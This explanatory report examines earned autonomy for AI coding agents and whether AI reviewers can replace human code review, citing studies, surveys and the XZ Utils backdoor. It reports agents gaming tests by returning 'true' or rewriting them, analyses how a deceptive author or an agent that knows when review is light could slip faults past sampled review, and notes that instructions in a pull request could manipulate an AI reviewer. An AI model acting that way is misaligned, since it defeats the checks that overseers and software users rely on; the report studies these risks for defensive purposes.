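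Full resets would keep most teams from ever collecting a long record. If Bashi's team switched models every twelve weeks, even 786 flawless changes would support only a fault rate below about 0.4% before the count returned to zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is stricter, since it treats a change to the prompts or to the software around the model as reopening the question. Under that rule, a team that edits its agent's instruction file every week would never have more than a week's record.

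Completely resetting the track record for each new version probably discards too much evidence. If a product's last five versions all had fault rates between 1% and 3%, the sixth is likely to be near that range. That is a reason to start the new version on moderate review for ordinary changes, but not to assume that its fault rate is below one in 1,000, which no earlier version showed either.

Teams can also collect evidence about a new version before relying on it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose replaying the same tasks with the old and new versions and comparing results. A team with 300 past tasks and good tests for them could run them all in a day or so, whereas 300 new changes might take weeks to accumulate. The replay would miss faults that the tests don't cover, and a newer model may have been trained on public solutions to the tasks. Khan and Kumar K S have not yet assembled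 such a collection of tasks.

### When the task is new

A record also becomes less relevant when the work changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Another restart usually fixes a failed one, but a badly handled key can lock the operators out of the system they need for the repair.

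*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) expresses this principle as a formula. An agent has a separate trust score in each field, starting at a neutral 0.5, and success in one field never raises its score in another. High-stakes decisions use a cautious version of the score that penalizes short records. Ten correct results out of ten give a score of 0.72, and 300 out of 300 give 0.99. While an agent is inactive, its ordinary score closes half the remaining gap to 0.5 every 30 days.

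The drift makes sense for a service that may have changed without notice or a codebase that has since changed, but less so for a fixed model, whose abilities don't fade with disuse.

Separate scores for each kind of change are more relevant but rest on less evidence. If Bashi's 786 changes had divided evenly among eight kinds, each kind would have had about 98, enough to support only the claim that its fault rate was below about 3%. Teams can reasonably pool changes that fail in similar ways, such as documentation fixes in two related products. Pooling documentation with login code would produce an impressive score that is almost useless for judging the login code. This is a particular risk with coding agents because so much of their work has been documentation, tests and routine updates.

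### The author who behaves well until it matters

All these methods assume that faults are accidental. A track record can mislead when faults are deliberate, as happened with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the project in late 2021. Over the next two years this person became a co-maintainer who could publish releases, and in early 2024 published two versions containing a hidden backdoor. Other accounts, possibly run by the same attacker, had pressed the original maintainer to accept more help.

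Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower. No reviewer had caught it, but the affected versions had not yet reached most Linux systems. Jia Tan's long record of helpful work had given the attacker the power to do harm.

A calculation shows why more clean changes would not have helped. Suppose 1% of authors are careful deceivers, who make no mistakes until they choose to, and honest authors introduce a fault in 1% of their changes. Out of 10,000 authors, 100 are deceivers and 9,900 are honest. All 100 deceivers get through their first 100 changes without a fault, but only about 3,620 of the honest authors do. Deceivers therefore make up about 2.7% of the authors with 100 clean changes, up from 1% of all authors.

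If all honest authors make faults at the same rate, 300 clean changes would raise the probability that the author is a deceiver to 17%. If half of them instead make a fault in only 0.1% of changes, the probability would be about 2.5%, because very careful honest authors would then produce most of the clean records. Under any such assumption, clean changes cannot reduce the probability below its starting point, because a deceiver is at least as likely as an honest author to produce them.

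Reputation scores have a related weakness when observers detect only some of the deception. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a score that rises when a sender honestly reports bad news, falls when observers catch the sender hiding it, and stays the same when they don't notice. Suppose a sender hides bad news half the time and observers catch one such deception in five. Under the paper's formula, the score would settle at about 83%, although the sender reports bad news honestly only 50% of the time.

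One reply is that long-term dealings discourage cheating, because an author who is caught loses a reputation that took years to build. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* relies on this argument when it says that memory turns a one-time bluff into a losing strategy. The argument holds as long as the reputation is worth more to the author than anything a single betrayal could gain. But some attackers would value access to a large share of the world's Linux servers far more than the reputation of an identity they made up.

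An AI model could fail in the same pattern without planning to. Its training, or an attacker who tampered with it, may have left a fault that appears only in conditions routine work never creates. The model's record will be clean until those conditions arise, and it won't show what they are.

Dodge's plan also illustrates how much an author can gain by knowing when review is light. Suppose an author submits 50 clean changes to end full review, then submits only faulty ones until a reviewer catches one. If reviewers check one change in ten, a catch takes ten faulty changes on average, and nine of them get through. The author then starts again, so nine of every 60 changes, or 15%, are uncaught faults. When faults were accidental and came at a steady rate, the worst average share of uncaught faults was 2.2%.

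Hryniewicz notes that critics consider the 15% figure unrealistic for a factory, since it assumes an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. That assumption is more realistic for a coding agent that can read the project's history and see which of its recent changes a person reviewed. If reviewers choose changes at random after submission, an author can't know which one they will read, but can still notice that most now go unread.

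It is safer to ignore an agent's track record when a change could do severe damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a person always approve actions that are irreversible or affect many systems, no matter how well earlier ones went. This recommendation doesn't assume any bad intent. If a failure is rare and very damaging, a team may never see enough cases to show that the agent can be left alone.

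### Schemes for autonomy that agents can earn and lose

Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose Soei, one of the more detailed systems of earned autonomy. It would grant an agent one of five levels of autonomy for each kind of task.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files | A log that separates successful edits from failed ones |
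| L2 | Return finished work without approval at each step | Checks behind every claim that work is complete, or a warning that they are missing |
| L3 | Run several sessions that build on one another | A trace of which exact file version passed between sessions |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | Signed proof of where each change came from, and independent tests of the result |

An agent would automatically lose a level if its results fell below the threshold, for example after a model update. This system takes into account whether the agent's work was properly checked, so a lack of reported faults means more than it would in a simple count of clean changes.

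Khan and Kumar K S tested only the part of Soei that observes agents, using 45 sessions from one developer. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of 322 items the agent marked complete after editing, only 136 (42.2%) had such a check after the edit and before the agent marked them complete. The proposed target for L3 is at least 95%.

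Even the 42.2% may be too high, because the prototype recorded that a check had run but not whether it had passed. But it also could not detect checks that the developer did by hand. The levels, thresholds and automatic demotion are still proposals, so there is no evidence yet on whether they would keep faults out.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for permission. Approvals make it less likely to ask about similar actions in the same part of the project, and denials make it more likely. In their example, five approvals on a file of minor helper functions reduce the checks there, while three denials on a file that other programs depend on increase them. The developer can withdraw trust on one topic and keep it on others, and can set limits that approvals cannot loosen.

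Even if each approval is counted as a change without faults, five approvals are very little evidence, since they are compatible with a fault rate as high as 45%. That may not matter for helper functions, where a mistake does little harm. A bigger concern is that an approval shows that the developer accepted the code, not that the code was right. Hedwig also uses failed tests and how carefully the developer seems to review, which should help, but a tired developer's approvals could still lead it to stop asking for review.

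In a small test of Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues invented 20 past decisions each for a cautious developer and a permissive one, then ran two short programming tasks containing 11 write operations. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked for approval six times, including all four times an AI judge considered it necessary. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, asked in only two of those four cases. With the permissive history, Hedwig still asked four times, although the judge saw no need to ask at all.

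Each setup ran only once, and no real developers took part. The experiment shows that past approvals can change an agent's behavior, and that written instructions alone don't reliably make an agent ask. It did not measure whether the resulting code had fewer faults, or whether Hedwig relaxed only where it was safe to do so.

### How teams grant autonomy in practice

In the public records, people rarely let automation make the final decision. Chung and Hassan found 21 automated merges without a recorded review among 29,585 pull requests (0.07%), and they treat that as an upper bound on merges that automation decided on its own. But most of their records are from mid-2025, and an agent may have decided some of the merges recorded under a person's name, as happened at Bashi.

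Products are also changing faster than those records suggest. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users could choose a different default, and large business customers still had to opt in. The change did not depend on how well Claude had performed in a particular project.

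Users tend to loosen control as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Some experienced users may have good evidence that the agent is reliable on their work. But this trust has no stated threshold, and nothing resets it when the model or the task changes.

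Meta's RADAR is closer to the proposals because its risk limit depends partly on the safety record of the instructions the AI tool follows. Each record covers one narrow job, and RADAR's other filters limit the harm if the record is misleading.

A company could test whether earned autonomy works by still fully reviewing a random half of the changes that qualify for lighter review, then comparing the share of each half that later needs a fix. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 changes per half. Meta could collect that many quickly, but at Bashi's pace it would take more than two years, and the agent would probably switch models long before the test ended.

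## Whether another AI can do the reviewing

People tire of reviewing, and an agent's track record rarely proves enough to justify skipping human review. Some developers therefore want other AI systems to take over, since a model doesn't get bored and can check a change in minutes. AI reviewers catch many faults, but in a November 2026 experiment, even the best one accepted almost half of a set of patches that looked right but were wrong. A second AI reviewer also tends to miss many of the same faults as the first.

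### The case for taking people out

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives two rules for the AI team at StrongDM, a security-software company: people may not write any of the code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's technology chief, says the team soon learned that ordinary tests could not replace reviewers. Agents passed narrow tests with shortcuts, such as code that just returned "true". They could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

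StrongDM's team now relies on "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do. It often stores them outside the codebase, and a language model helps judge what share of the attempts would satisfy the user. The software runs against clones of services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive, so the team can try thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be too dangerous to cause on the real services. People are left with what StrongDM calls "intent specification and systems-level correction", which roughly means deciding what the software should do and stepping in when the whole system goes wrong.

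These checks depend on AI too. Given the rule against hand-written code, agents presumably built the clones. If an agent misunderstands how Okta handles an expired login, the clone and the product may contain the same mistake, and every scenario will pass. McCarthy explains how a team can work without reviewers but gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so the essay doesn't show how good the resulting software is.

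*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes an academic case for the same change. Monperrus argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval provides little assurance while the queue of unreviewed changes grows. An agent can read the full files and their history, propose a fix and test it. Monperrus would let an independent agent approve routine features, bug fixes and refactors, and would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that the law requires a named person to answer for. The paper presents no new experiment, and part of its evidence is how well agents solve programming problems, which is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's solution.

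### The case for a person behind every merge

Other organizations, by contrast, require human review of every pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites guidelines to this effect from the Linux distribution Debian and the security organization OWASP. The engineer Addy Osmani argues that a team that skips review only defers the work.

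AI review also raises the question of who answers for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation is not prepared for it. If a flaw in StrongDM's software let an intruder in, customers would still hold the company responsible, but no employee would have examined the code.

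The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Monperrus still wants people to approve dangerous changes, and a person can take responsibility for a merge without reading every line. They disagree mainly about ordinary features and bug fixes, which make up much of a team's work and are sometimes more dangerous than they look.

Open-source projects seem to be moving toward more human review of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had used the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents'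 work gets more independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### When an AI's approval counts

Administrators can now let GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires before merging (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, September 1, 2026). According to GitHub's documentation, such an approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval.

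A project that requires one approval could therefore merge code that no second person has read. In 2025, GitHub wrote in the title of a blog post, which Newman and colleagues cite, that developers "will always own the merge button". That may still be literally true, since approving a change and merging it are separate steps. The new feature at least makes the record clearer than it was at Bashi, where agents sent approvals through a person's account.

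The reviewer may not be very independent of the author, though. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, so Copilot can both write a change and review it.

Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it means a pull request could include an instruction to ignore a certain kind of fault that would apply to its own review. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the problem of text that manipulates an AI reviewer. A team that turns on Copilot's approvals could reduce the risk by using the file restrictions to require a person's approval for any change to the instruction files.

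### Ninety patches that passed their tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of AI reviewers. An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the paper and computed its statistics, and the authors then reviewed both. Shen develops Trust My Bot, the tool whose review feature prompted the study, and Zhang is also a member. Their ties to the tool would more naturally favor a flattering result than the one they published.

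Coding agents had written the 90 patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites, and every patch had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the code and run tests but could not look up the official fix.

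| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
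| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort helped, although Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical support. Opus made nearly all of its gain between low and medium effort, while the cheaper models needed high effort to come close to Opus. The choice of model made little difference at high effort, where the three models accepted 25, 27 and 28 wrong patches.

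An AI reviewer is useful as a filter but weak as the only check. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one submitted patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort would reduce that to about one in eleven among accepted patches. AI checkers can do much better when the danger is obvious, and Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of planted commands. But the patches in Shen and colleagues' study were hard cases that had already passed a set of tests.

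The reviewers may also be better than these results suggest, because the stricter tests sometimes checked behavior that the original problem report may not have required. Shen and colleagues used Opus to judge this as well as to review the patches. It judged that the report clearly required the tested behavior for only six of the wrong patches and did not require it for 32. As a reviewer at high effort, Opus accepted one of those six and 17 of the 32. Some of the 17 acceptances may have been reasonable, but six patches are too few to show that Opus is good at catching clear violations.

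Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the fault in their comments, including 14 of the 25 by Opus at high effort. The models may have treated the faulty behavior as outside the request. The person who asked for the change can usually judge that better, but only if they read the comments. A merge gate that checks only the verdict would accept the patch in all 111 cases.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

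A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 20%.

Real pairs usually fall in between, partly because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all faults are easy enough that both reviewers catch them, and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 20% overall. Even if their misses on the hard faults are independent, both will miss 16% of the hard half, or 8% of all faults. That is twice the 4% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, even without any shared training.

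The patch experiment shows a larger overlap. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches, but Shen and colleagues' counts imply that both missed 21. Haiku accepted 81% of the patches that Opus had missed and only 24% of those that Opus had caught. If some of those patches were in fact acceptable, part of this overlap comes from both models being right to accept them.

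Asking the same model again may add even less. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and never changed its verdict.

### What a different model adds

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between accurate models, so better models may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) notes that on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

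The problem extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from code review, but the comparison suggests that models from three companies can offer less variety than three people.

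Song's own experiment is closer to code review. Claude wrote 30 pieces of work, and Song planted 150 errors in them. When Claude did two reviews, both found 52.2% of the errors that either one found, compared with 37% to 46% when two different models did the reviews. Together, two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of all the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

This is some evidence for mixing models, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not clearly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and on those Claude checked its own work better than the other models did. The records of Claude's reviews were less reliable, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain.

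Having a different model review code can make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution and submitted a final version without running the code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
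|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's failed solutions and broke five that worked. Codex repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. The best reviewed version of Codex's work still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone, at nearly twice the cost. For these tasks, choosing the better writer would have been more useful than adding a reviewer. An AI reviewer that only comments cannot break working code itself, but an agent that automatically follows its suggestions could.

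Shared errors can also start with the instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that agents had written from one specification. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Many of the failures came from a few weak points in the specification. Taking a majority vote among several programs still reduced failures, so even partial independence helped. But if a specification is ambiguous, the writer and the reviewer may both misread it, and the person who wanted the feature may be the only one who notices.

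Haiku caught five of the 26 wrong patches that Opus missed, or 19%. A human reviewer could therefore be valuable even with a modest catch rate, since a person who caught more than 19% would add more than Haiku did. However, Haiku's review cost less than a cent, and a person's would take many minutes. Nobody gave these patches to human reviewers, so it is unclear who would have done better.

### What a team loses besides fault-finding

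Human review teaches people how the code works and trains them to judge it, which an AI reviewer would not do even if it caught every fault. Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners say about these effects in a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. AI models labeled the claims, and the researchers then worked out by hand a theory of how 26 factors, including reviewers' workload, skill and understanding of the code, affect one another.

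They conclude that AI's effect on software quality depends on the team's expertise and how the team organizes review. This complicates the plan to have people review only difficult changes, because people develop much of the judgment those changes require by reviewing ordinary ones. If agents take over the routine reviews, the remaining human reviewers may get worse at the difficult ones.

The theory consists of hypotheses based on opinions and does not measure lost skill. Early adopters and companies selling AI tools write more than their share of such opinions, and AI may have written some of them.

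A survey by Newman and colleagues gives firmer evidence of what developers experience. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company (presumably Microsoft, where three of the four authors work) and received 2,590 survey responses in summer 2026. Not everyone answered every question.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on high-level concerns, such as design | 71% | 14% |
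| Talking to authors in review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The last difference could be due to chance, so the clearest loss is in what people learn from each other. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through" between the team's language models. Another hesitated to let a review agent run alone because reviewing was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. The shift toward design may be a gain, since AI can handle much of the minor detail. But some interviewees said they had moved to high-level review because there was too much code to read closely.

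Most respondents liked AI review, and 78% said it had improved their own reviews. But 54% said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46% worried as often about having relied on the AI too much. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier than others did to keep up with the volume of pull requests, perhaps because the people with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

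None of these answers measure skill directly. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived, so the survey provides little evidence about whether people who have always had an AI reviewer learn to find faults without one.

Monperrus concedes that automated approval also leaves a gap in responsibility when a change causes harm, because law and company rules usually expect a named person to have made the decision. Naming the author instead may not close that gap. In the survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain their changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. If an AI also does the review, the team may not discover that nobody understands a change until they have to repair it.

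Many teams therefore use AI review before human review instead of replacing it. Of the strategies Newman and colleagues asked about, developers rated as most helpful a review by the author or an AI tool before a colleague sees the code. At that stage, the AI can save the colleague time even if it misses some faults. The arrangement works less well if the colleague reads the change less carefully because the AI found nothing.
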